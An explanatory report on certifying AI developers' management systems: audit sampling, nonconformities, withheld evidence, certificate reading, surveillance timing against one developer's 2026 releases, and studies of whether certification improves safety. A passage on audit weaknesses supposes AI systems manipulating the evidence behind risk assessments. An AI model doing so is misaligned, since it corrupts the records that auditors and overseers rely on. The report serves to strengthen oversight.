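Auditors also sample within each release. An evaluation might produce 4,000 answers from the model, each marked harmless or dangerous. If the markers labeled 80 dangerous answers harmless, a random sample of 50 from the 4,000 would miss all 80 about 36% of the time. Even if the sample included one, the auditor or an expert on the team would have to recognize it as dangerous.

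With AI releases, counting records is easier than judging evaluations. If the auditors examined all 12 releases, they would have 12 evaluations to judge, and an hour is not enough to judge one properly. Because audit time is limited, a sensible plan would be to check the records of every release and then study one or two evaluations in depth, starting with that of the most capable model.

### Recording and grading nonconformities

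Besides naming the requirement, a nonconformity has to describe the evidence in detail. For the version problem at Example AI, the auditor could write:

> Section 4.2 of the release procedure requires the safety team to evaluate the version to be released. The company released version 7.3 on 31 March. The only toxin evaluation on file covers version 7.1. According to the training logs, the model was trained for two more weeks between these versions.

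The auditors discuss the finding with the client to make sure the evidence is accurate, but they must not suggest the cause or the solution. If the client still disagrees, the auditors record the disagreement. They may also note opportunities for improvement, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 doesn't allow them to record a nonconformity this way.

The standard defines a major nonconformity as one that affects the management system's capability to achieve its intended results (reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry, *Major nonconformity*). Examples are significant doubt that the client has effective control of a process, or several minor nonconformities that together point to a systemic failure. LRQA defines a minor nonconformity as a weakness that has not significantly affected this capability but that the client needs to address.

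If the auditor sampled ten changes at Example Payroll and found that one had been tested only after release, the auditor would probably grade the finding as minor. If four of the ten had been tested only after release, the finding would be major, because staff would no longer be following the rule to test before release.

This way of grading depends mainly on whether lapses form a pattern, so it suits frequent, reversible work better than model releases. A single untested release out of 12 could cause serious harm if that model helps people make a toxin, even though it might look like an isolated lapse. An auditor can still grade it as major on the ground that it raises significant doubt about control of the release process. To avoid leaving this to each auditor, a certification scheme for AI developers should classify any release without a required safety evaluation as a major nonconformity.

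LRQA's definition of a major nonconformity is broader than the standard's because it includes significant doubt about whether the client can meet its "public commitments". A published safety framework is a public commitment, so a developer audited by LRQA could receive a major nonconformity for failing to follow it, if the failure fell within the scope of the audit.

### What the client must fix, and who decides

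The auditors present their conclusions and their recommendation on certification at a closing meeting, and remind the client that they saw only a sample. In the written report, they give the evidence for each finding and list any departures from the audit plan and any unresolved issues. They also state whether the management system is effective and whether the scope is appropriate.

The client then has to analyse the cause of each nonconformity and propose both a correction, which deals with the case at hand, and a corrective action, which removes the cause. Example AI could correct the version problem by evaluating version 7.3 now. As a corrective action, it might change its deployment software to reject any version without a matching evaluation.

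For a major nonconformity, the certification body must review, accept and verify both remedies before it can issue the certificate. For a minor one, it only has to accept the client's plan. A newly certified company may therefore still have known weaknesses. This is reasonable when the weakness is a late review of a database change, but less so when it is a gap in monitoring a powerful model.

If the certification body can't verify the remedies for major nonconformities within six months of the last day of stage 2, it must conduct another stage 2 before recommending certification. If Example AI's stage 2 ended on 30 April, the certification body would have until 30 October to verify the remedies. The limit exists because evidence about the rest of the management system goes out of date in the meantime. A shorter limit would make sense for AI developers, since one could release several models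 in six months.

Example AI could offer version 7.3 to the public throughout the six months, because the limit does not restrict what a developer offers. The certification body could only withhold the certificate. If the auditors find an immediate and serious danger, the team leader must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certification body. The certification body may change or end the audit, but it needs the client's consent to tell outsiders, unless the law or a contract, such as its agreement with the accreditation body, provides for disclosure.

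The auditors only recommend certification. People at the certification body who did not carry out the audit make the decision. They receive the audit report, the client's response to any nonconformities and the auditors' recommendation. ISO/IEC 42006 requires whoever reviews an AI audit report to meet much the same standard of knowledge as the auditors, but it allows the person who makes the final decision to know less if someone else has reviewed the report.

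This separation protects against an auditor who has become too friendly with the client or graded a finding carelessly. It is weaker against problems the auditor missed. If the report on Example AI states only that "the toxin evaluation showed no significant effect", the reviewer has no reason to suspect that seven people succeeded with the model and three without it. The reviewer also works for the same company as the auditors and shares their interest in keeping the client. For AI audits, the report should include the main figures from each evaluation the auditors relied on, so the reviewer can question them.

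### When the developer withholds evidence

Both ISO/IEC supplements have a rule for confidential evidence. The service management supplement requires the certification body to ask, before it agrees to the audit, whether the client will withhold any documents or records. The body then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without them. If it cannot, the audit must wait until the client arranges access. ISO/IEC 42006, the AI supplement, has much the same rule and gives source code and raw data as examples of what a client might withhold.

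The word "essential" means that a developer may keep something secret if the auditors can reach a sound conclusion by other means. For an AI developer, whether they can do so depends on the kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Whether the audit can do without it | A workable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Usually, because the auditors need to know who can copy the weights and do not need a copy themselves | Access logs, a demonstration of the access controls, and a checksum (a short code calculated from a file) to confirm that the tested and released versions are identical |
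| Evaluation data | Rarely, because a summary doesn't show how the testers reached their scores | The auditors choose the sample and read it on the developer's computers; a biologist reads the dangerous answers |
| Security-sensitive results, such as successful attacks on the safeguards | Only in part, because the auditors need to see that staff fixed the weaknesses | The auditors choose several attacks from a list without technical details and follow each one from discovery to repair |

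Developers have good reason to be careful about giving auditors access. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest measures from other sensitive industries, including reading rooms, escorts and a log of every file a reviewer opens. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive material to only some members of the team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. These measures would give enough access for most of a certification audit, but specialist auditors who test the models would need deeper access.

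The rule is weak because the certification body decides what is essential, and it loses the fee if the audit doesn't take place. If Example AI offered a two-page summary of its toxin evaluation and kept the raw scores secret, a lenient certification body could accept the summary. The rule also depends on the client answering honestly, since auditors can't ask for a test they don't know about. A certification scheme for AI developers should list the evidence that is always essential, including at least raw evaluation results, a complete register of trained models and the minutes of release decisions.

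Auditors can also lose access to evidence during the audit, for example because the reading room is closed or the only person who understands the data is on holiday. The ISO draft advises the team leader to report missing documents to the client and the manager of the audit programme, who then have to decide whether to continue or suspend the audit. Continuing with the remaining items is easier, but it is a mistake if the missing item is the evaluation of the most capable model.

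### How these audits go wrong

An audit is most likely to fail by checking documents without examining the work they describe. The signs are findings only about missing signatures and outdated version numbers, and a report that describes the release procedure at length without discussing any actual release. Auditors who asked no questions about the content of the developer's evaluations probably didn't assess any of them.

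The client may also steer the sample. It might offer three "representative" releases before the auditors have seen the full list, or provide files it tidied up the week before. The auditors should be suspicious if every record in the sample is recent and complete, if many documents have creation dates just before stage 2, or if an internal audit finished a few days earlier and found nothing.

Staff who hold back tend to give similar answers. Several testers may describe the release decision in the same phrases, for example. They may also look at their manager before replying. It is also a bad sign if the auditors interviewed only people who supported a release.

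Some auditors find problems and then play them down. They may record a client's failure to follow its own procedure as an "opportunity for improvement", or list five minor nonconformities for skipped evaluation steps without discussing whether they add up to a major one. They may also report the same minor finding year after year, accepting a new plan to correct it each time. The report's reviewer can spot all of these without visiting the client, so if the certification body lets them through, the problem goes beyond one auditor.

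Auditors can also be too harsh, usually because they don't understand the work. If a tester departs from the written plan by replacing an outdated test with a better one, an inexperienced auditor might record a nonconformity without asking why the tester changed it. The testers may then decide to keep the old test next time. Signs that an auditor has been too harsh are a recorded disagreement on a technical point and the lack of a technical expert on the audit team.

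## Reading the certificate and keeping it valid

If Example AI Ltd passes its audit, the certification body gives it a one- or two-page certificate. The audit report is confidential, so customers usually see only the certificate. They need to know what each line of it means and how much can change at the company before the auditors return.

### The lines of a certificate

ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists what every management system certificate must contain. For AI, ISO/IEC 42006 adds an authorized signature and two further items, according to the text that NABCB reproduces. ISO also includes a certificate template as an annex to ISO/IEC 42006, but certification bodies don't have to use it. Example AI's certificate might look like this:

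| Line | Entry | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Example AI Ltd, London and Dublin | Only this company and these sites, not a parent or subsidiary with a similar name |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The year matters, because a later edition may have different requirements |
| Scope | All general-purpose AI models that the company trains, and so on | Anything missing here is outside the certificate |
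| Statement of applicability | Version 4 | The controls that the company applied at the time; ask for this version |
| Dates | Issued 15 June 2026, expires 14 June 2029 | The issue date may not be earlier than the certification decision |
| Number | AI-0417, revision 1 | Identifies the certificate and distinguishes it from older versions |
| Certification body | Name, address, mark and signature | The organization to ask whether the certificate is still valid |
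| Accreditation symbol | The national accreditation body's symbol | Optional, and worth checking in that body's register |
| Limit on use | "This certificate does not authorize the labelling of products, processes or services" | Required for AI management systems |

An AI certificate has an easily overlooked line that identifies the version of the holder's statement of applicability. An ISO/IEC 20000-1 certificate has no such line, because that standard does not let the holder leave out requirements. Example AI might drop a control in September and issue version 5 of its statement, while the certificate on its website still refers to version 4. A customer who asks only for "the statement of applicability" could then get a different version from the one on the certificate.

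The dates can also be misleading, because "Certified since 2026" can be accurate even if certification lapsed for several months. A certification body that renews a lapsed certificate may keep the original certification date, but it must then show when the current three-year cycle starts and ends, when the previous cycle expired, and when the recertification audit took place.

### Rules against misreading

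A certificate holder may not put the certification mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any way that suggests the product conforms to a standard. The holder may state on the packaging that it has a certified management system, if the statement names the holder, the type of system, the standard and the certification body. Labels fixed to the product count as part of the product.

These rules are easier to apply to packaged goods than to software. A chatbot's window is presumably part of the product, so the mark doesn't belong there, but a correctly worded statement about the certification on the company's website is fine. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also bans the mark from laboratory test reports. A system card, in which a developer publishes test results for a new model, is similar enough that it shouldn't carry the mark either.

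The certification body must act against misleading claims. It can ask for a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicize the misuse or take legal action. At each annual visit, auditors check how the holder uses the certificate, but a misleading advertisement could run for months between visits unless somebody complains.

A certificate also does not prove that the company obeys the law, because a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit. The auditors only have to determine whether the management system can ensure that the client meets its legal and contractual requirements. For example, SB 53 requires a risk summary with each new model. The auditors can ask who follows changes in the law and which step of the release procedure produces the summary, and if a release has no summary, they can record that the procedure failed. The certificate does not show that a published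 summary contains enough to satisfy the law, and it does not bind the authorities or the courts.

### Four public claims compared with what a certificate asserts

By issuing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the certification body makes this assertion:

> On the date of our decision, we concluded from a sample of evidence that the holder's AI management system met the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001:2023, except for any minor nonconformities that the holder had an accepted plan to correct. This conclusion applies to the system within the stated scope and with the controls in the stated version of its statement of applicability.

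Companies rarely word their claims this cautiously. Of four public claims, the closest is *Snode achieves ISO/IEC 42001 certification for responsible AI governance* (2026), a press release from Snode Technologies, a South African cyber defence company. Snode names the standard and its edition, the certification body (SanCert) and the scope (providing AI tools for certain security services), and makes clear that the certificate covers its management system. But it also describes the standard as "ensuring" that AI systems are ethical, transparent and compliant, which no set of process requirements can do.

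Anthropic also wrote in January 2025 that its certificate was for its AI management system, and named the certification and accreditation bodies. It listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the key elements. Auditors can confirm that a company tests and monitors its systems as its procedures require, but the standard has no measure of rigour, and the certificate does not show that the systems behave as intended.

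Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) reports that the software group Dynascale passed with "zero non-conformances". This is a good result, but it means only that the auditors found none in their sample. The founders say their systems "are governed to the highest international benchmarks". The systems are governed to an international standard, but "highest" is inaccurate because the standard sets minimum requirements. The newspaper also reports that Dynascale has extended its "certified practices" to all its recent products. The company may well use the same practices for all of them, but the certificate covers only the products within its scope.

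Salesforce announced "ISO 42001 accreditation for Agentforce, Einstein (AI Platform) and Slack AI". The headline correctly calls it a certification, because accreditation is what certification bodies receive. Naming the products gives readers some idea of the scope, but the sentence sounds as if the products themselves had passed. Salesforce also mentions its commitment to managing AI "in compliance with laws and ethical expectations". The commitment is unobjectionable, but many readers will think the auditors confirmed it because it appears next to the news of an audit.

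All four companies could have avoided these problems with one sentence: "[Certification body], accredited by [accreditation body], has certified our AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001:2023 for [scope]."

### The three-year cycle

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body conducts surveillance audits in the first and second years after its certification decision and a recertification audit in the third, before the certificate expires. It must conduct a surveillance audit at least once every calendar year except the recertification year, and the first must take place within 12 months of the decision. Surveillance audits can be more than a year apart, so Example AI's auditors could come in February 2027 and again in May 2028, 15 months later.

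A surveillance audit can cover only part of the management system, but the auditors always look at internal audits, management reviews, complaints, changes, the use of certification marks, and what the client has done about earlier nonconformities. They must also consider whether the system is still effective. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to adapt its surveillance programme to the risks of the client's AI systems and to justify that programme.

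Following up on earlier findings can require judgement. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that in 2024 it completed a round of safety evaluations three days later than its policy's three-month interval allowed. In the next version of the policy, Anthropic extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. A surveillance auditor would have to decide whether the new interval removed the cause of the delay or only the requirement the company missed. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but an auditor should ask for evidence that the evaluations improved.

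Someone who took no part in the audit must make the initial decision to certify. After a positive surveillance audit, the certification body can keep the certificate in force on the team leader's conclusion alone. Other staff monitor the auditors' reports in general, and step in if the leader reports a major nonconformity or another reason to consider suspension. A lenient team leader is therefore less likely to be challenged in the second year than in the first.

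Recertification covers the whole system again, including its record over the full cycle. The certificate lapses if the client doesn't resolve every major nonconformity before it expires. The certification body can restore it within six months by completing the outstanding work. After that, restoring it requires at least a new stage 2 audit.

Between planned visits, the certification body can audit a developer at short notice or unannounced to investigate a complaint, respond to a change or follow up on a suspension. It must tell clients in advance under what conditions this can happen, so a developer can't claim that the contract doesn't allow it.

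The certification body must suspend the certificate if the client seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, refuses the scheduled audits or asks for a suspension. The certificate is then invalid, usually for no more than six months. If the client does not solve the problem in time, the body withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope. After a withdrawal, the client must stop using advertisements that mention the certificate.

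Reducing the scope makes sense for an IT provider with one badly run data centre. For an AI developer, it could exclude the most important activity from the certificate. If Example AI repeatedly released models without evaluating them, taking "release decisions" out of the scope would leave it with a valid certificate for everything else. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the scope to include all significant processes, which should prevent this, and a strict certification body would withdraw the certificate instead.

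### Anthropic's 2026 between two annual visits

Anthropic publishes enough dates to compare a leading developer's year of releases with this cycle. Its *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date it may retire each model, apparently one year after release. Counting back a year puts the release of 15 models on 12 dates between 5 February and 9 November 2026. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic deprecated in June, would be a sixteenth, but the list gives no date from which to work out its release.

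The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five new versions of its safety framework over the same period.

| Version, and date it took effect | Main change | Models released under it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite | None |
| 3.1, 2 April | Clearer threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Opus 4.7 |
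| 3.2, 29 April | A trust that appoints some of the company's directors can request outside reviews of risk reports | None |
| 3.3, 26 May | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 |
| 3.4, 8 July | AI research threshold revised again; fewer staff receive unredacted risk reports | Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |

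Anthropic announced its certificate on 13 January 2025, so its first surveillance audit was due by mid-January 2026. If the auditors come every January, all 15 models and all five revisions fall between two visits. The auditors may come in the autumn instead, since the Cloud Security Alliance dates its register entry for the certificate 21 October 2025. If they come on that date each year, 13 of the 15 models and all five revisions still fall between two visits.

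An auditor checking these 15 releases would need four versions of the policy and should look closely at releases made near a change of version. Opus 4.8 came out two days after Anthropic revised its weapons threshold, and its testing almost certainly began before the revision. The auditor should ask which threshold the testers used and whether the result would have been the same under the other. An auditor who read only the current version would not know to ask this. The dates are not evidence that Anthropic changed the threshold to permit the release.

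### Which changes the developer has to report

The certified company must tell its certification body "without delay" about anything that may affect its management system's ability to keep meeting the requirements. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 include changes in ownership, key managers or technical staff, sites or the scope of operations, and major changes to the management system and its processes, though the standard doesn't define "major".

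Most changes a developer makes are too minor to report. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* show that on 28 October 2026 the company raised the maximum request size for its models from 32 to 128 megabytes. Changes to safety testing are harder to classify. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways round its own safeguards. The aim was to match or exceed the combined findings of the outsiders who search for such weaknesses in return for rewards.

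Two events in November were more important. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had determined that it met the threshold in its policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not consider its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. On 30 November, its chief executive wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

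The table applies the reporting duty to these changes. It assumes that the Responsible Scaling Policy is part of the certified management system.

| Change in 2026 | Report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3.0 of the policy | Yes | It changed how the company decides which safeguards it needs |
| Version 3.1 | Probably not | Anthropic describes the changes as mostly clarifications |
| New weapons threshold in version 3.3 | Arguable | The procedure stayed the same, but a limit that decides its outcome moved |
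| A new model released under the existing procedure | No | The procedure exists to handle such releases |
| Larger requests | No | The change has no bearing on the requirements |
| Automated search for weaknesses | Only if it replaces a required test | An additional test strengthens the process without altering it |
| AI research threshold met | Yes, on a sensible reading | The company expects conditions that its current procedures may not suit |
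| Pause in general releases | Yes | It changes the release process and may leave more models in internal use only |

A developer could argue that it need not report a change to the weapons threshold, since the standard refers to major changes in "the management system and processes" and the process did not change. A certification scheme for AI developers should explicitly require them to report every change to a capability threshold or a condition for release. The developer would only need to e-mail a document it has already published.

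When a developer reports a change, the certification body must take action "as appropriate", which does not automatically mean an audit. It could visit the following week or put a note in the file for next January.

### Where the "process" defence stops working

A certification body could reply that the number of models is irrelevant because the certificate covers the process for handling change, not each model. This is a good defence. Example Payroll makes 200 changes a year, and nobody expects an auditor to examine each one. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a developer to repeat its risk assessment when it proposes a significant change, and auditors have more chances to check this in a year with 15 releases. Anthropic has chosen a similar schedule for its own policy, promising a review by an outside party about once a year, focused on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

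The defence depends on the process changing little between visits. If the auditors had visited each January, they would have examined Anthropic's procedures under version 2.2, but 13 of the year's 15 models came out under later versions. Unless the certification body arranged an extra audit, the certificate would have stayed valid all year even though the auditors had not yet seen those versions in use.

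A release process can also become less reliable even if its written procedure has not changed since it passed the previous year's audit. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments, and that developers should then consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence. If a model wrote the test report, summarized the logs and drafted the minutes, the records could agree perfectly because the same model produced them all, and the staff auditors interview might know little more than the documents contain.

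Annual audits can also detect failures late. If a developer skipped an evaluation before a release on 5 February, auditors who came every January would not find out until 11 months later. By then, the developer could have replaced the model several times, and any harm from it would already have occurred.

The certification rules allow a shorter delay. A scheme can set a cycle other than three years, and the certification body can already audit at short notice in response to a change. The scheme could require developers of the most capable models to have an extra audit within, say, 60 days of rewriting their safety framework or determining that they have reached one of their own thresholds. Anthropic would then have had two extra audits in 2026, one after the rewrite in February and another after the determination in November.

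## Whether a conforming process means safer AI systems

Extra audits after major changes would keep a developer's certificate up to date, but customers would still want to know whether certified developers build safer models. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study comparing the safety records of certified and uncertified AI developers. The available evidence comes from older management system standards. In the best study, certified workplaces had fewer injuries on average, and certification was probably part of the reason. This gives modest support for certifying AI developers, but little reason to trust a particular model because its developer is certified.

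### Three claims behind "certification works"

People who say that certification works may be making any of these claims:

- Certified organizations are safer than others.
- Certification made them safer.
- This product or site is safe, because the organization behind it is certified.

Certification may be correlated with safer AI systems, and it may also make them safer, but either can be true without the other. Suppose careful developers apply for certificates because they expect to pass easily, while careless ones stay away. Customers could then use the certificate to find careful developers even if the audits changed nothing. If a law instead required every developer to get certified and all of them improved equally, certification would have made AI safer, but the certificate would no longer help customers choose between developers.

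A customer deciding whether to use a particular model needs the third claim. It is the hardest to support, because a better-than-average organization can still make a dangerous product.

### Workplace injuries and OHSAS 18001

OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 has replaced, was a standard for managing health and safety at work. Like ISO/IEC 20000-1, it required procedures, not results, so a factory with many injuries could conform.

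In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016, provided by some of the world's largest certification bodies, with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' injury figures for individual workplaces. Certified workplaces had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, partly because safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification.

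To separate this from the effect of certification, the researchers matched each certified workplace with a similar uncertified one and compared how the two changed over several years before and after certification. Toffel explains the method in BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. If cases fell from ten a year to nine at the uncertified workplace and from ten to seven at the certified one, the researchers would attribute two cases of the three-case drop to certification.

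By this method, certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%. BSI, which sells certification, puts the number of certified workplaces in the study at roughly 300 and writes that the research could "conclusively prove" the benefit of such a standard. That claim is too strong. A company might hire a new safety director who buys better machine guards and also applies for a certificate. The matched workplace would have no such director, so the estimated effect of certification would include the effect of the guards. Still, this is the best study of the question, because it measures injuries instead of opinions and follows the same workplaces over time.

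Even if the estimate is exactly right, it is little help in judging a single workplace. If two similar factories would each average ten cases a year, and certification lowers the average at one of them to eight, chance will still give the certified factory more cases than the other in about 28% of years. This assumes that cases occur independently.

The Spanish study *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) reports less favourable results. It used a government survey in which interviewers asked managers at 5,147 firms about accidents in the previous two years.

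| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms (1,898) | Uncertified firms (3,249) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with time off work | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant in this simple comparison, and it went against the certified firms. Their rate was almost 13 times as high, but this probably depends on very few deaths. Each group's figure is the average of its firms' rates, so one death in a certified firm with ten employees adds about 0.05 to the certified group's average. About ten such deaths would account for the whole gap. Certification on its own explained no more than 0.1% of the variation between firms.

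Certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents once the researchers allowed for industry and size, but certification, industry and size together explained less than 5% of the variation. Some managers may also have misunderstood the survey's question about certification. Almost 37% of the firms counted as certified, which is surprisingly high given that more than a quarter of the sample had fewer than ten employees.

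Across 51 branches of industry, those with higher accident rates had a larger share of certified firms, with correlations of about 0.62 for both minor and serious accidents. Metalworking and construction had the highest shares. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that firms in dangerous industries seek certificates to look responsible, and that many adopt the standard mainly on paper. A simpler possible explanation is that these firms have more accidents to prevent and their customers may insist on a certificate.

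The two studies are compatible, since dangerous industries may have more certificates even if, among similar workplaces, the safer ones are more likely to apply. The Spanish survey collected data at only one point in time, so it can't show whether the certified firms had been less safe before certification. Smaller studies have had mixed results. According to Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues' review, accident rates fell with certification at 149 Spanish firms, but researchers found no such effect at four Colombian petrochemical companies or at six companies in Iran.

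The same pattern could appear in AI. The developers of the most capable models face the most questions about safety and have the most to gain from a certificate. Certified developers might then have more serious incidents than uncertified ones, even if certification had made each of them safer.

### Quality and environmental standards

ISO 9001 is a quality standard that doesn't address safety, so any effect on injuries would be a by-product of orderly management. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted the standard with similar ones that did not, using a sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

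One possible explanation is that the adopters had fewer minor injuries but no fewer severe ones, which cost the most. The published summary doesn't show whether this is true. If so, this should worry anyone who hopes that an orderly process will prevent AI catastrophes, because the improvement would not have extended to the worst cases.

Research on ISO 14001, the environmental standard, is more extensive. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied more than 3,000 US facilities regulated as major sources of air pollution. The "weak swords" are the standard's weak monitoring and penalties, but certified facilities still cut their emissions more than the others did. The result held after the researchers accounted for each facility's earlier emissions and legal compliance record, and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification.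 Only 151 of the facilities were certified, according to *Greener standards, cleaner production?* (2025), which reviews the research on ISO 14001.

Of the 16 earlier studies in that review, eight linked certification to better environmental results, though one of these had no uncertified facilities for comparison. Six found no significant difference, and two had mixed results. Most of the six compared small groups and could easily have missed a modest effect. But one, by King and colleagues, covered 7,899 US facilities, more than any other study in the review. Results can also depend on what researchers measure. Jeong and Lee found that certified South Korean plants installed more pollution control equipment, which reduced emissions but made the plants less energy-efficient.

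*Greener standards, cleaner production?* includes a new study of 512 multinational companies from 2013 to 2022, which measures the share of each company's facilities that were certified. Going from no certified facilities to all certified corresponded to about 16% less energy per unit of output in the same year. The direction of this result is easier to believe than its size, because the model also assumes that most of each year's change carries over to the next. Taken literally, that implies energy use per unit of output would eventually fall by more than 99%.

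The study in the review most relevant to an AI customer is a small one by Aravind and Christmann, which compared toxic emissions at 72 US facilities. It found no significant difference overall between certified and uncertified facilities. However, certified facilities that implemented the standard thoroughly had better environmental results than uncertified ones, while those that implemented it poorly did not. Both groups had the same certificate, so an outsider who saw only the certificate could not have told them apart.

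Many other papers rely on what managers say about their own companies. *Adoption and Outcomes of ISO 14001*, a review of 94 papers published between 1996 and 2015, describes much of this literature as similar and even redundant, so more questionnaires of the same kind would add little.

### What companies report about ISO/IEC 20000

For ISO/IEC 20000, the evidence consists mainly of such questionnaires. *Benefits of ISO 20000 IT service management certification* (Cots, Casadesus and Marimon, 2014) reports a survey of certified organizations in Spain that received 105 responses. It sorts the benefits respondents perceived into internal and external ones and tests how these relate to satisfaction with the standard. *Why Firms Seek ISO 20000 Certification* (Disterer, 2012) also relies on adopters' accounts of their motives and the benefits they experienced.

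These surveys can show why companies value the standard, but not whether certified providers have fewer outages, because they did not compare outage records with those of uncertified providers. A manager who spent a year and a large budget on a certificate also has a reason to call it worthwhile. Providers routinely record outages and repair times, so researchers could test this by comparing several years of records from before and after certification, as Viswanathan and colleagues did with injuries.

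### The Ali Enterprises fire

Ali Enterprises made clothes in Karachi, Pakistan, mainly for the German discount chain KiK. In August 2012, the Italian certification body RINA certified the factory to SA8000, a standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. A local firm had done the audit for RINA. About three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire in the factory killed more than 250 people. Many could not escape because exits were locked and the windows had bars.

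The certificate was almost new, so gradual changes after the audit can't explain why it misled people. Somebody may have unlocked the doors for the auditors, but the barred windows would have been hard to hide. Even an auditor without an engineering degree could have asked how several hundred people would leave the building in a fire.

In 2020, a court in Karachi found that the fire was arson connected with an extortion demand, and sentenced two men to death. Auditors of working conditions could not have stopped the arsonists, but they should have checked whether workers could escape a fire, whatever its cause.

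The legal proceedings in Europe did not establish whether the audit was negligent. A German court in Dortmund dismissed a claim against KiK in January 2019 because the time limit under Pakistani law had expired. Survivors' representatives complained about RINA to the Italian office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, but mediation there ended in 2020 without an agreement.

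The fire shows that a certified site can be unsafe, even from hazards that the standard covers. It doesn't show that factories with SA8000 certificates are more dangerous than others, or that certification has no effect on average. Testing either claim would require comparing the number of fires and deaths at certified and uncertified factories. For AI, the ban on outsourced audits in ISO/IEC 42006 would rule out one part of the arrangement, but auditors employed by the certification body can also miss hazards.

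### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French company whose breast implants went to roughly 300,000 women worldwide. European law required an outside body to assess the company's quality system, and PIP used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. PIP had approval for implants filled with medical-grade silicone gel, but for years it filled many of them with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone.

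TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told the police that staff hid the evidence before the auditors arrived. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and the authorities withdrew the implants. A court in Marseille convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

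Courts disagreed about the certifier's responsibility. A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it should have inspected the implants or the company's business records. In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that certifiers in this role had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine products or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take every step needed to fulfil their obligations. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then dismissed the patient's claim because it saw no sign that TÜV Rheinland had such evidence. In another case in 2020, the same court accepted that certifiers can in principle owe patients damages.

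In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018, and in May 2021 an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The French dispute was partly about purchasing records. PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold, and anyone who compared the two figures could have noticed.

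PIP shows that a company can have a certified quality system and deliberately make a different product from the one the system describes. An auditor who compares a company's procedures with records prepared for the visit may find that they match perfectly. PIP's staff hid barrels of gel from auditors, so the case is weaker evidence about honest companies. It also doesn't prove that the audits had no benefit for the rest of PIP's production.

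An AI developer could deceive auditors in a similar way by showing them test results for one version of a model and selling another, or by leaving a training run out of its records. Auditors could compare the cloud supplier's invoices with the developer's register of trained models, which would be like comparing gel purchases with implants. If the invoices showed three months of heavy computing for which the register listed no model, the auditors could ask what the computing was for. An announced visit gives a dishonest developer time to prepare an answer. European law has since made unannounced visits compulsory for makers of devices such as implants.

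### What carries over to AI

The findings on injuries probably carry over best to AI problems that are frequent and easy to count, such as outages, leaks of customers' data and support chatbots promising refunds the company doesn't offer. A developer that records each case, finds the cause and checks the fix should have fewer of them after a year. Researchers could test this by comparing incidents per million conversations before and after certification. They would have to allow for better monitoring, since a developer that starts looking for incidents will find more of them.

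Catastrophic failures are too rare for a study comparing certified and uncertified developers. In the simplest statistical model, researchers need about 350 injuries in an uncertified group and 280 in a certified group of the same size to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction. Three hundred workplaces in each group, with one or two injuries each a year, would supply enough data within a year. Suppose, for illustration, that an uncertified AI developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and that certification halves it. To have the same chance of detecting this much larger effect, researchers would need about 4,700 years of operation in each group. With ten certified and ten uncertified developers, the study would take 470 years and require more catastrophes than society could tolerate.

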